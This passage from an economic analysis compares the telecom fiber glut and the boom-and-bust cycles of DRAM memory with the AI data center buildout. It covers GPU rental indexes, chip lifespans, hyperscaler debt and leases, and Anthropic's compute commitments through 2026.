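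Larger companies also absorbed weaker ones, and regulators accepted mergers that they would once have blocked. In 2005 SBC, one of the regional companies created by AT&T's 1984 breakup, merged with what remained of AT&T and took its name. Noam measured concentration with the Herfindahl index, which adds up the squares of companies' percentage market shares, so four equal companies would score 2,500. Across the main telecom markets, the average rose from 1,828 in 1996, when Congress passed a law meant to increase competition, to 2,261 in 2005.

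### What the telecom bust did to research and later users

The bust hurt research more than it hurt the internet's growth. Lucent cut its research and development budget by 34% in its 2002 financial year, though the budget rose as a share of revenue because sales fell faster (The Vindicator's *Bell Labs struggles to regain its glory*). AT&T cut its research support from about $140 million in 2001 to less than $60 million in 2004 (the National Research Council's *Renewing U.S. Telecommunications Research*, 2006). Venture capital for telecom start-ups fell from nearly $5 billion in the second quarter of 2000 to roughly $560 million a quarter two years later, and was still at that level in 2006 (same report).

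The cuts also changed what researchers worked on. People inside and outside the laboratories descended from the old AT&T told the National Research Council that 80–90% of the work there now focused on short-term innovation. The council traces the decline in long-term research back to the company's 1984 breakup. Industry researchers wrote about 70% of the papers in one leading journal in 1970 and about 7% in 2003, a fall too large for three bad years to explain. But the bust made the decline worse, and several prominent researchers moved to universities in search of stable funding. If AI companies cut in the same way, safety research with no immediate use in a product would be especially at risk.

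Cheap capacity did not produce an obvious surge in use, at least at first. Odlyzko studied the link between the US and SWITCH, the Swiss academic network. The operators tripled the link's capacity in late 1998, when it was badly congested, and expanded it almost fivefold in 2000. Traffic grew faster for a short time after the first upgrade, then returned to its usual pace, which averaged 88% a year over almost five years. This is only one academic link, and growth might have slowed if the operators had not expanded it. But the US figures for 2001 and 2002 also show no acceleration in traffic as prices collapsed.

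Later companies probably did benefit. Gabriel expected online movies to use up much of the spare bandwidth, but watching them required fast home connections, which took years to spread. YouTube launched in 2005, five years after the crash began. Its founders did not have to wait for new cables across the country, though it is hard to say how much later such a service would have appeared without the glut.

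### How many memory makers became three

Memory makers have been through boom and bust many times. Intel introduced the first commercially successful DRAM chip in 1970. *The Chicken Game and the Amplified Semiconductor Cycle* (Lee, 2015) reports that during the downturns of the 1970s, American companies cut their investment while Japanese rivals added capacity and took their customers. Intel left the DRAM business in 1985. Samsung of South Korea then took customers from the Japanese makers in the same way, by investing heavily when others were short of money.

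| Period | Companies that left or lost the lead | Companies that gained |
|---|---|---|
| 1970s to mid-1980s | Intel and most other American makers | Japanese makers |
| Late 1980s to early 1990s | Japanese makers lost the lead | Samsung |
| 2001–2002 | Toshiba and Mitsubishi left | Samsung and Micron |
| 2008–2009 | Qimonda of Germany went bankrupt | Samsung |
| 2012 | Elpida of Japan went bankrupt | Micron, which bought it |

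In 1995 the ten largest memory chip makers had about 80% of the market. By 2013, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron together had more than 90%, according to McKinsey's *Memory*. IBM, Texas Instruments and LG were among the companies that left the market between those years.

Newcomers did not replace them because entry had become too expensive. A factory large enough to compete cost $4 million in 1971 and $3 billion in 2004. Customers see little difference between one maker's chips and another's, so makers compete on price, and the price of each generation falls quickly. A 4-megabit chip sold for around $40 when the leading makers began mass production and for about $2 within four years. A company that skipped one round of investment might then have to spend more to make a chip than its rivals charged for one.

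### The crash of 2008

In 2006, memory chips were scarce. Personal computers were selling better than expected in China and other emerging markets, and Samsung had switched some DRAM lines to flash, the storage memory that Apple needed for its new iPods. High profits encouraged manufacturers to expand. Worldwide capacity for DRAM and flash rose from about 850,000 silicon wafers a month in 2005 to 2.1 million in 2008, according to McKinsey.

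Memory chip makers were already losing money in 2007, but most kept expanding. In 2008 prices fell below even the cost of materials, so some companies would have saved cash by stopping production. The industry lost a record $8 billion in the first three quarters of that year. Lee explains the companies' behavior as a game of chicken, in which each hopes the others will give up first. Market share mattered because a maker that produces more learns faster how to cut its costs.

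The financial crisis worsened an already weak memory market. DRAM prices dropped by 21% in the week after the bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008, according to the Chip History Center's *The DRAM crash of 2008*. Companies finally began to close production lines that month, and TrendForce (2009) estimated that the cuts removed nearly 20% of world capacity. The cuts came too late to keep production from growing by more than 20% in 2008, and the price of a bit of memory fell by 55% that year, according to the Chip History Center.

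Telecom companies lost funding while traffic was still growing quickly. In the memory chip industry, a glut had already weakened companies when the financial crisis hit. An AI bust could follow either order, but one that starts with a glut might be harder to see coming, because builders can keep raising money for some time after they have built too much.

Governments tried to save their domestic memory chip makers. IEEE Spectrum's *Bailouts for memory makers* reported that the German state of Saxony promised Qimonda a loan of about $205 million and that Taiwan planned to offer its makers roughly $6 billion. Qimonda still went bankrupt. Prices recovered in 2009, but between 2010 and 2012 every maker except Samsung was losing money again. McKinsey suspects that in some cases public money encouraged companies to expand or kept them in business. If so, it would have delayed the closures that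 other makers needed for prices to recover.

### Memory kept improving, but prices went both ways

Technical progress continued despite the cycles. The number of bits a dollar could buy grew exponentially over roughly four decades, through every downturn. Competition forced makers to adopt new methods even while they were losing money.

Over shorter periods, however, a bust could first speed up the fall in prices and then reverse it. Makers cut both capacity and production in 2009, and the price of a bit rose by 77% between January and December. Together with the 55% fall of 2008, this left the price only about 20% below where it had started two years earlier:

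0.45 × 1.77 ≈ 0.80

If the price had followed the industry's long-term trend of halving every two years, it would have been 50% lower. Customers who bought in late 2008 got a bargain, but those who waited a year paid more than they would have if prices had followed the trend. Compute prices for AI developers could likewise fall below trend and then rise above it if chipmakers responded to a glut by cutting production sharply.

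The survivors then grew with fewer factories. McKinsey reports that DRAM output, measured in wafers, fell by 15% between 2008 and 2015. Makers fitted more bits onto each wafer, until that became harder around 2015. Computing capacity therefore need not fall when investment does, as long as engineers can still get more out of each chip.

Qimonda's failure removed a different technical approach. The company was the main backer of "trench" memory, which stores charge in holes cut into the silicon and uses less power. But trench chips were already six months to a year behind the rival design, and their market share had fallen from 23% in 2006 to 8% in 2008, according to TrendForce. Qimonda had also announced a new technology to replace them, so the crash probably ended a method that was already in decline.

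According to Lee, no new company entered the DRAM business between 2000 and 2014. Existing makers bought the leftover factories cheaply, as when Micron bought Elpida. Memory buyers benefited from low prices for a year or so, but the surviving sellers' increased market power lasted much longer.

### Why chipmakers hesitate to expand now

With only three large memory chip makers left, each could see that building a factory would lower its own prices. On calls with investors after 2012, executives said they cared more about profit than market share and would not add capacity to win customers from each other. Some companies hired experts from oil and gas, where producers have long sold a standard product made in very expensive plants. Lee concluded in 2015 that the industry's booms and busts were fading.

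McKinsey's view was too optimistic. When it wrote, Samsung was already building a $14 billion factory, and SK Hynix planned to spend $26 billion on two more over ten years. Memory prices slumped again in 2022 and 2023, while the same three companies controlled the market. Having fewer makers removes the most reckless competition, but three companies can still misjudge demand at the same time.

This history may be one reason memory makers have not expanded faster during the AI boom. They have seen rivals borrow to build at the top of the market and then disappear, and a shortage is very profitable for the companies that remain. But caution is hard to separate from the physical limits that Micron blames, and Micron would have reason to cite those limits even if it were holding back on purpose.

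TSMC is cautious for a different reason. It makes chips to its customers' designs and did not go through the DRAM price wars. It worries about its customers' forecasts, but it is still expanding.

These few suppliers' restraint in adding capacity limits how much cloud companies can overbuild, because they can install only the chips that get made, but it also prolongs shortages. After a crash it could slow the recovery, because suppliers that had just lost money would want firm evidence of demand before building again.

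### How AI data centers differ

| | Telecom networks around 2000 | Memory chips, 2006–2009 | AI data centers in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asset life | Decades for fiber, much less for its equipment | Years for a factory, but its methods date quickly | Perhaps 3–6 years for chips, much longer for buildings |
| Build time | Long for a new cable route, short for new equipment on it | About 2–3 years for a new factory, by today's figures | 2–3 years for a building, up to 5 for large transformers |
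| Growth in demand | Internet traffic roughly doubled each year | Uneven, and desktop PC demand fell 18% from 2007 to 2009 | Fast, but known mainly from company statements |
| Debt | Very high, including loans from suppliers | High at several makers that later failed | Low relative to profits at the largest hyperscalers, high at many neoclouds |
| Number of suppliers | About 40 companies with American internet backbones | Several large makers, later three | A handful of large builders, three memory makers and one dominant chip manufacturer |
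| What a crash leaves | Fiber, ducts and rights of way | Factories for the survivors and briefly cheap chips | Buildings with power, and chips that age fast |

Spare fiber was so cheap that a carrier had good reason to bury ten fibers and light one. AI chips are too expensive for any cloud company to buy ten and use one. An AI glut should therefore leave a much smaller share of capacity idle than the telecom glut did, though each idle unit would cost its owner far more. The closest match to unused, or "dark", fiber is a building with a power connection and no chips. Owners can hold such a site fairly cheaply and install better chips later, just as carriers later attached better equipment to old fiber.

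AI hardware has a shorter useful life than fiber, so an AI glut is also likely to clear faster and leave less behind. But the difference is smaller than it seems, because a telecom network can become obsolete long before it wears out. In 2002 operators switched off the first transatlantic fiber cable, which could carry only about an eighteenth as much as a single wavelength on the newest cables. Odlyzko argued that when traffic doubled annually, a 25-year contract for capacity was useful for only about three years. The telecom boom's lasting assets were its routes and glass fiber, and the AI boom's may be its power connections.

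The hyperscalers' profits make a sudden collapse like that of 2000 less likely, but they could also make a glut last longer. Samsung used its cash to expand during memory chip downturns while weaker rivals were cutting back, which kept prices low and helped drive some of those rivals out of the market. A rich cloud company could do the same to neoclouds that depend on loans. AI developers would then have cheap compute for a few years, but fewer companies to rent it from later.

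### Booms that did not crash

The overbuilding of telecom networks and memory chips is well known partly because it ended so badly. Judging AI by famous bubbles leaves out the booms that paid off, such as the American telephone network, although a monopoly built most of it.

Some networks grew during the telecom crash. The number of American mobile phone subscribers rose by more than 22% in the year to June 2001, to 118 million. Few mobile carriers were making a profit, but most people expected the business to last. Cable television companies had spent heavily to upgrade their lines, and their revenue still grew by 12% in 2001, according to Gabriel. Both industries had customers who paid every month, while many of the new long-distance carriers had built for traffic that had not yet arrived.

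A crash does not always mean that an industry was a mistake. Noam notes that hundreds of companies once made cars, and most failed while the industry grew enormous. A fair estimate of how often investment booms end in a glut would have to include cars, telephones and cable television as well as fiber and memory. It would also have to count what happened to users, not only to investors.

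## Chip rents, idle capacity and shortages since 2023

The market for renting AI chips is only a few years old, but it has swung from shortage to surplus and back. Rents for Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, fell by more than half in about two years, and in early 2025 many new data centers in China stood idle. By early 2026, customers outside China could hardly find chips to rent. Some rents began to fall again in autumn 2026, reviving fears of a glut.

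### From shortage to surplus and back

SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, has tracked H100 rents since 2023. The table gives figures in dollars per GPU-hour from its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. On-demand customers rent by the hour and can stop at any time.

| Period | Composite index | On-demand | One-year contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2023 | 6.62 | No figure | 2.65–3.30 |
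| Second quarter of 2024 | 4.77 | 3.90 | 2.20–2.50 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 3.91 | 2.85–3.15 | 1.90–2.10 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 3.34 | 2.50–3.00 | 1.80–2.10 |
| October 2025 | 2.84 | 2.20–3.00 | 1.45–1.95 |
| January 2026 | 2.82 | 2.20–3.00 | 1.50–2.05 |
| March 2026 | 2.80 | Sold out | 2.00–2.70 |

Competition caused part of the fall. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, rental companies had plenty of chips and cut prices to keep them in use before Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, could undercut them. SemiAnalysis' *AI Neocloud Playbook and Anatomy* noted that on-demand rents were already dropping before Blackwell arrived.

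China had a more visible surplus. MIT Technology Review's *China built hundreds of AI data centers to catch the AI boom* (2025) cited Chinese press reports that up to 80% of the country's new computing capacity was unused, though that figure is rough. The monthly rent for a server with eight H100s had fallen from about 180,000 yuan to 75,000. Many investors had built in remote regions with cheap electricity, expecting to rent chips for training. Demand then shifted toward inference, which works better close to users, so much of the surplus was in the wrong places, as in the telecom glut.

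Rents turned upward in late 2025. AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, and tools that make images and video needed far more inference. The typical one-year H100 contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, and on-demand chips of every type sold out. Some owners renewed H100 contracts at the rates they had charged two or three years earlier. Customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September.

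When the memory shortage sent memory prices soaring in January, server makers raised their own prices by more than their costs had risen. Some cloud companies then postponed or abandoned projects that no longer looked profitable. Others made servers even scarcer by rushing to buy them before prices rose further. High prices eventually bring more supply, as in the cobweb model, but the rush to order can worsen a shortage first. Tighter lending can also raise chip rents, because fewer companies can afford to add chips.

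Rents for the B200, a Blackwell chip, moved even faster. Tunguz reported that an index from Ornn, which sells rental data, rose from $2.31 in early March to $4.95 in late April. The index peaked at $6.11 on May 30, then slipped. TechNews' *輝達 B200 租賃報價回落 Kalshi 交易員：難回前高* (2026) relayed a CNBC report that traders on Kalshi, a prediction market, doubted the index would regain that peak.

The June dip was brief and did not start a glut. By September, GPU supply had "gone to zero", according to *ClusterMAX 3.0* (Nanos, Harshe and Kruse, 2026). In November, spot rents for a B200 were 28% higher than in May, based on Silicon Data figures in TMTPost's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*.

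### Why the rent indexes disagree

An AI chip's rental price varies by index. In November 2026, Silicon Data's B200 index reached $7.21. Late that month, EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the same chip at $9.52. Much of the difference comes from what each index counts.

Ornn uses completed trades instead of advertised prices, according to *Investing in Ornn* by a16z crypto, an investor in the company. Chowdhry (2026), in *Intercontinental Exchange and Ornn Launching Suite Of GPU Compute Futures Contracts*, explains that these are spot trades, meaning rentals for immediate use. They are good evidence of what somebody paid that day, but they leave out long private contracts.

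Silicon Data collects prices from many rental platforms and adjusts them for differences between machines. Silicon Data (2025) reported using 3.5 million data points for its H100 index. It separates neocloud rents from hyperscaler rents. The futures described in CME Group's *The new currency for the AI economy* will follow only neocloud on-demand rents.

SemiAnalysis has two measures of chip rents. One is a composite that combines prices from all kinds of sellers, gives hyperscalers more weight, and rejects sudden jumps that look like errors. For the H100, it also includes contract surveys. The other, a one-year contract index, relies on a monthly survey of more than 100 buyers and sellers. The two can differ widely. Between October 2025 and March 2026, the contract index rose by almost 40%, while the composite fell by 1%.

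The composite didn't show the shortage partly because on-demand sellers keep their posted prices fixed as the share of chips rented rises and falls, and change them only when they have too many idle chips or none left. An index of posted prices could also fail to show the start of a glut, because chips would go idle before sellers cut prices.

Advertised prices can also be well above what customers pay. In mid-October 2026, a neocloud transaction index put the H100's rental price at $2.74 an hour, while the middle advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The advertised figure came from only 36 listings.

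Spot indexes also exaggerate changes in what the average customer pays, because most rentals run for at least six months. Suppose 80 of 100 chips are on contracts at $2 an hour and the other 20 rent on demand at $4. The average is $2.40. If the on-demand rent doubles to $8, a spot index rises by 100%, but the average rises by only a third, to $3.20. A developer whose contracts are about to end is much more exposed to changes in spot rents than one that has just signed a five-year contract.

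It is unclear which prices move first. Tunguz thinks spot rents lead contract rents by about 90 days, while SemiAnalysis finds that posted prices often follow contracts. Both could be right if traded spot prices move first and posted prices last. According to Willkie's *Great Question. Let’s Break It Down* (2026), the US futures regulator, the CFTC, believes that the market is fragmented and that most prices come from opaque private deals.

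### What forward prices missed

Silicon Data publishes a forward curve, which shows the industry's "collective expectation" of future on-demand prices, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). In November 2025, the curve implied that renting a B200 would cost $3.91 an hour a year later. Silicon Data's index later reached $7.21, 84% above that price.

Most people expected H100 rents to keep falling, which was understandable because rents had fallen for two years and Blackwell chips were arriving. Few foresaw how much compute agents would use. Since the market was so wrong about one year, its expectations are weak evidence about a glut in 2028.

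In late 2026, customers still seemed to expect the shortage to ease. Between May and November, prices rose by 22% for 12-month B200 contracts and 14% for 24-month contracts, both less than the rise in the spot rent. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that customers paid about $40 million a year per megawatt of capacity on contracts of three to six months, compared with $9.7–18.7 million on five-year contracts.

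Expected price falls are only one possible reason for this gap. Owners also accept less for a long contract because it protects them from empty data centers and helps them borrow. Some of the five-year contracts may also date from before the shortage. The discount is not universal, as SiliconANGLE reported in April that some companies were paying more than the current rent to secure chips for later.

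### The price cuts of autumn 2026

In late November, SemiAnalysis told clients it saw signs that rents were cooling more broadly. Its first example was SpaceX, which rents out chips from its AI data centers in and around Memphis. According to Parekh (2026, *AI*), SpaceX cut the rent for small clusters of Blackwell chips from $15–15.50 an hour to $10–12.

Anthropic also reportedly decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s, a later version of the H100. SpaceX offered them to new tenants from early 2027 at about $5 an hour, 23% below the market rate. Ornn's index had fallen 24% from its recent peak for the B300, 16% for the H200 and about 9% for the B200.

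SpaceX had its own reasons to cut prices. Large customers such as Anthropic and Google were already paying about $10–12, so the cut ended a premium that only smaller customers had paid. Most of SpaceX's leases are also short, and large numbers of newer Nvidia chips are due in 2027, so SpaceX would want to sign customers early.

The returned H200s were about 0.3% of the 16.3 million AI chips that JPMorgan expected manufacturers to ship in 2026. Anthropic may simply have wanted newer chips. Still, in early 2026 AI developers were renewing their H100 and H200 leases, which kept those chips off the market. If even one large developer stops renewing, smaller customers will have more chips to choose from.

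There were other signs of spare capacity. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus of servers. Brokers told The Information that some AI startups were quietly trying to rent out capacity (*Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*).

Unsold servers and sublet chips don't prove that users have stopped wanting compute. Servers can go unsold because buyers have no building with enough electricity to run them. Some tenants were already subletting their chips in early 2026, when almost nobody could find one to rent. A startup may sublet because it overestimated its own needs or because it sees a chance to profit from a shortage.

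In the week to November 28, B300 rents fell by 5.7% on the measure EconoTimes reported, but B200 rents rose by 4.7%, and H100 and H200 rents also rose. At the end of November, B200 rents were still 48% higher than in late August. Early December readings were also higher than those three months earlier.

A new US rule may increase the supply of chips in some places. Since November 19, the US has required licenses for advanced AI chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Chinese developers had been renting Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia without importing them. SemiAnalysis expects sellers to redirect some of these chips to the US.

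The rule changes who may rent chips without changing demand for them. Rents could fall in the US while Chinese developers face a worse shortage. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites unnamed sources who said that the Chinese developer Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost this access entirely.

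### Why token prices can fall while rents rise

AI companies usually charge by the token, a short piece of text. Between late August and the end of November, Anthropic's token prices fell by 49% while B200 rents rose by 48%, according to Parekh. At first sight, one of these figures suggests weak demand and the other strong demand. They can fit together because chips can produce more tokens per hour:

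compute cost per token = rent per chip-hour / tokens per chip-hour

Suppose a chip rents for $6 an hour and produces 20 million tokens an hour, so a million tokens cost $0.30. If engineers then raise the chip's output to 60 million tokens an hour, a million tokens cost $0.15 even if the rent rises to $9.

Better methods probably do not explain the whole change. By Parekh's figures, each chip would have to produce about 2.9 times as many tokens as three months earlier for a developer to keep the same profit margin. Developers may be accepting lower profits, and customers may be switching to cheaper models. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) attributes the fall in token prices to cheap open-source models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic.

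Token prices are hard to interpret because the product keeps changing. The Innermost Loop's *The First Frontier AI Token Price Index* cites an OpenAI estimate that the cost of a given level of AI ability falls about fortyfold a year. But many customers keep moving to better models, so the average price per token falls much less.

Demand for chips rises when usage grows faster than efficiency. If each chip produces three times as many tokens and users want four times as many, developers need a third more chips. Rents can then rise even as tokens become cheaper.

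If token prices fall by 49%, usage has to roughly double to keep developers' revenue the same. Phillips reports that usage has surged but that growth in spending has slowed sharply. Ara Kharazian, lead economist at the payments company Ramp, told him that the businesses using AI most were slowing their spending fastest. Ramp's data do not cover every company, but this is a more serious warning than a price cut by one company that rents out chips. Developers whose revenue is growing more slowly cannot keep paying higher rents unless investors cover the difference.

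### How fast capacity can grow

The research group Epoch AI estimated in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after growing roughly sixfold in 2023. If supply grew 2.5-fold in a year and demand only doubled, supply would exceed demand by 25% at the old rent. Since rents rose in 2026, demand must have grown faster than the supply available to rent.

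Capacity for running agents has grown faster still, because newer chips are especially good at this. Epoch AI's *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year* (2026) estimates that this capacity, across all chips sold to date, grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, and forecasts slower growth ahead. Chip counts alone miss much of this growth. JPMorgan expected shipments to rise 61% from 10.1 million in 2025 to 16.3 million in 2026, then 43% to 23.3 million in 2027.

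More chips are useful only if data centers have room for them. Besides long waits for transformers and turbines, builders face growing local opposition. On November 3, 2026, voters in 10 U.S. states decided 41 local measures to restrict data center construction, by CNBC's count. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026).

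A local ban may only move a project to another town, but the move delays it. Bans also protect the owners of existing data centers, who can charge more if competitors can't build nearby. In the short run, memory is a tighter limit than local bans. The market researcher IDC estimates that supply agreements and AI orders already take up about half of available memory capacity, according to Android Authority's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (2026).

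These limits make a large worldwide glut less likely, but a local surplus is still possible where chips arrive before the power to run them. The shortage could also ease suddenly if many delayed buildings get power at about the same time.

### How long chips stay useful

Old chips have kept their value better than many investors expected. Nvidia announced the A100 in 2020, but according to Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference*, its spot rent rose 20% between March and September 2026, even though owners listed 13% more A100s. Over the same period, the share of listed A100s being rented rose from 74% to 90%, so the number rented rose by about 37%.

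A100 rents may have risen partly because old chips remain competitive at some jobs. Ornn estimated that, with the chips fully used, running gpt-oss-120b, an open model that anyone can download, cost $0.12 per million tokens on an A100, $0.27 on an H100 and $0.15 on a B200. On an older model that uses all of its parameters for every token, the B200 was much cheaper than the A100. The measurements came from different setups, and Ornn does not claim that demand for open models caused the rise in A100 rents.

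Ornn's estimated price for a five-year A100 contract was 80% of its price for a one-month contract, even though the chip would be more than 11 years old by the end of the longer contract. For the B200, the figure was 54%. Short-term B200 rents were unusually high and had further to fall, so the difference doesn't mean that A100s will outlast B200s. The prices are also analysts' estimates, which nobody has necessarily agreed to pay.

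A chip's useful life depends on rents as well as on the chip itself. Suppose electricity and upkeep cost $0.50 an hour. If the rent starts at $4 an hour and falls by 30% a year, the chip is worth running for almost six years. If the rent falls by half each year, that drops to three years.

Accountants have to choose a lifespan for chips in advance. Chancellor noted that Google and Microsoft had moved from three years to six by 2025. But in its annual report for 2024, Amazon shortened the expected life of some of its servers from six years to five, citing the faster pace of AI development. A company with $30 billion of chips would record a cost of $5 billion a year over a six-year life, or $10 billion a year over a three-year life.

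The rental evidence supports the longer estimates of chip life for now, but it comes from a shortage, when customers will take almost any chip. In a glut, rents would fall and owners would switch off old chips sooner. Scarce electricity can also shorten a chip's life, since an owner with a fixed power supply may earn more by replacing a working A100 with a chip that does more work per watt. A lender that assumes a six-year life because A100s are busy today could lose money in a glut, when its borrowers are also in trouble.

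### Glut or shortage?

The evidence suggests that chips were still in short supply at the end of 2026, though the shortage had begun to ease for some of them. Short-term rents were still far above what owners needed to recover construction costs. Cape Fear Advisors estimated the cost of building a megawatt of capacity, spread over five years, at $8.6–11.4 million a year. Short contracts paid about $40 million a year per megawatt, so rents would have to fall by more than 70% to match that cost. Owners also had to pay for electricity, staff and interest, so a somewhat smaller fall would bring rents down to their total costs, but rents fell far less than that in autumn 2026.

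Owners with long contracts have less room to absorb higher costs. The cheapest five-year contract, between Microsoft and the data center company IREN, paid $9.7 million per megawatt, which is within the range of construction costs. An owner that locked in a low rent could therefore struggle even during a shortage if its costs rose.

High occupancy of old chips, scarce memory and B200 rents well above their August level point to a continuing shortage. The best evidence for a coming glut is slower growth in customers' spending and the many new chips due in 2027. Returned H200s and unsold servers would become much stronger evidence of a glut if rents for several kinds of chip kept falling for months and more chips sat idle despite the lower rents.

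Even then, public data would leave out much of the market. Hyperscalers do not publish how many of their own chips are idle, and developers do not reveal how much of their rented capacity they use. Rent indexes also cannot separate demand funded by customers from demand funded by investors. An AI startup that spends $100 million of venture capital on compute pushes up rents just as much as one that earned the money from its users, but its demand could vanish as soon as its investors stop funding it.

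## Who has borrowed and promised what to build AI data centers

Much of the money behind AI data centers has been promised but not yet paid. The largest cloud companies pay for construction with their profits and, increasingly, with borrowed money. Developers such as Anthropic own little of the hardware they use, but they have promised to spend hundreds of billions of dollars renting it, and landlords and chip suppliers borrow against those promises. If one developer's revenue fell short, lenders could lose money on the buildings and chips it had promised to rent.

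### Profits, bonds and leases

Amazon, Alphabet and Meta reported a little under $300 billion of combined capital spending for 2025. By spring 2026, analysts expected the five largest hyperscalers to spend nearly $690 billion that year and $870 billion in 2027, according to the bond investor PIMCO. At the start of the year the forecast had been about $480 billion. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout* (Wang and Chen, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs model that puts all AI-related capital spending at $765 billion for 2026 and about $1.6 trillion for 2031.

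Hyperscalers used to pay for nearly all of their AI data centers with their own cash. The Bank of England estimates that their AI-related bond sales will exceed $305 billion in 2026, more than double the 2025 total, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). That would be about 8% of all bonds sold that year by companies with good credit ratings. Even if none of the money went to repay older debt, it would cover less than half of the hyperscalers' expected capital spending.

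Leases are a less visible obligation because a company records most of the cost on its balance sheet only when the lease begins. PIMCO counted $822 billion of leases that hyperscalers had signed but not yet recorded on their balance sheets, up from $675 billion at the end of February. PIMCO also found that hyperscalers' capital spending is growing faster relative to their assets than telecom carriers' spending did in the late 1990s, but takes up a smaller share of the cash their businesses generate.

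Wang and Chen give a simple test of whether revenue can support spending on this scale. Each year, AI revenue must at least equal:

capital spending / useful life + running costs + cost of capital × money invested

If the whole $690 billion buys equipment that lasts six years, and investors want an 8% return, the equipment has to earn $115 billion a year to cover its replacement and about $55 billion a year for investors. That is about $170 billion a year before the cost of electricity and staff. If the equipment lasts only three years, the total is about $285 billion. The true figure is lower because part of the money goes on buildings, which last much longer, but these totals cover only one year of construction. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was equivalent to about $68 billion a year, and cloud companies receive only part of that.

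### Loans that depend on chips and their makers

Neoclouds and data center developers cannot borrow as cheaply as Microsoft. They often offer lenders the chips as security, along with a well-known customer's contract to rent those chips. Some of the money is private credit, meaning loans from investment funds instead of banks or the public bond market.

Many companies can depend on the same chips, as one arrangement for Anthropic shows. The investment firms Apollo and Blackstone set out to raise about $36 billion for a company whose only purpose was to buy Google's TPU chips and lease them to Anthropic, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*. They planned to sell about $31 billion of senior notes, whose holders are repaid first, and $4.5 billion of riskier notes. The resulting company has about $35 billion of debt, and Broadcom, which helps make the chips, guarantees $29 billion of it,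 according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

Broadcom gains sales that might not happen without its guarantee. If Anthropic stopped paying, Broadcom could lose future orders and have to cover the debt on old ones. Lucent and Nortel had both kinds of loss in the telecom crash. Broadcom's guarantee looks safer for now because Anthropic has large revenue and plenty of cash, whereas Lucent's customers were often new carriers with few users. But the guarantee is about four times as large as Lucent's customer loan commitments in early 2000, before adjusting for inflation.

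Google and Amazon are even more entangled with Anthropic, since they own shares in it, rent computing capacity to it, buy its models and compete with it. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Broadcom could provide up to $42 billion of financing for Anthropic's infrastructure, Google $20 billion and Amazon $15 billion. PIMCO warns that demand that suppliers help finance can keep a boom going for a while, but only paying users can justify it.

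### Why Anthropic's commitments have so many totals

Anthropic had to publish its finances in an S-1, the document a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before it sells shares to the public. Its revenue grew twelvefold in 2025 to nearly $4.6 billion, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Puts a $518 Billion Price Tag on AI Ambition* (2026). It made an operating loss of more than $8 billion that year, according to Almazora's *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (2026). Revenue reached $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026).

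Anthropic's net loss of $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026 is a poor measure of its ability to pay its bills. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the loss to an accounting rule under which the recorded cost of notes that investors can exchange for shares rose with Anthropic's value. Over the same six months, the company took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent.

Its compute commitments are harder to pin down. Press reports between September and November 2026 gave at least six different totals.

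| Reported total | Source | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| $518 billion | PYMNTS and Almazora, September | The overall compute bill, in reports a month before the public filing |
| $475 billion, or up to $750 billion | Kahn, October | Future purchases from cloud companies; the higher figure adds chip leases |
| $542–567 billion | Forlini, October | $417 billion of agreements, plus $125–150 billion of capacity for 2028–2031 |
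| Roughly $800 billion | Mowshowitz, October | A rounded total for all compute commitments |
| $895.4 billion | Rijo, November | Purchase commitments and leases, including those signed after September 30 |
| $900.9 billion | EconoTimes, November | The same measure a week later |

Some of these totals leave out whole categories. By June 30, Anthropic had about $265.6 billion of minimum purchase commitments and $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026). New and amended agreements after that date added about $245 billion. These three figures add up to $832 billion, close to Mowshowitz's estimate, but they overlap somewhat, so the sum overstates the deals it covers. Anthropic also expects to use $125–150 billion of TPU capacity between 2028 and 2031. It leaves that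 estimate out of its table of commitments, but Forlini includes it.

The other cause is timing. At the end of 2025, purchase commitments and unstarted leases came to at most $105 billion. Forlini dates $417 billion of agreements to the same day, but most of them were probably signed later, since that amount is hard to reconcile with the smaller figure. The November total is the best to use because Anthropic itself added up the purchases and leases.

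EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion of the $900.9 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 30, 2026, and that Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. Nearly all the rest comes between 2031 and 2045.

### What Anthropic cannot cancel

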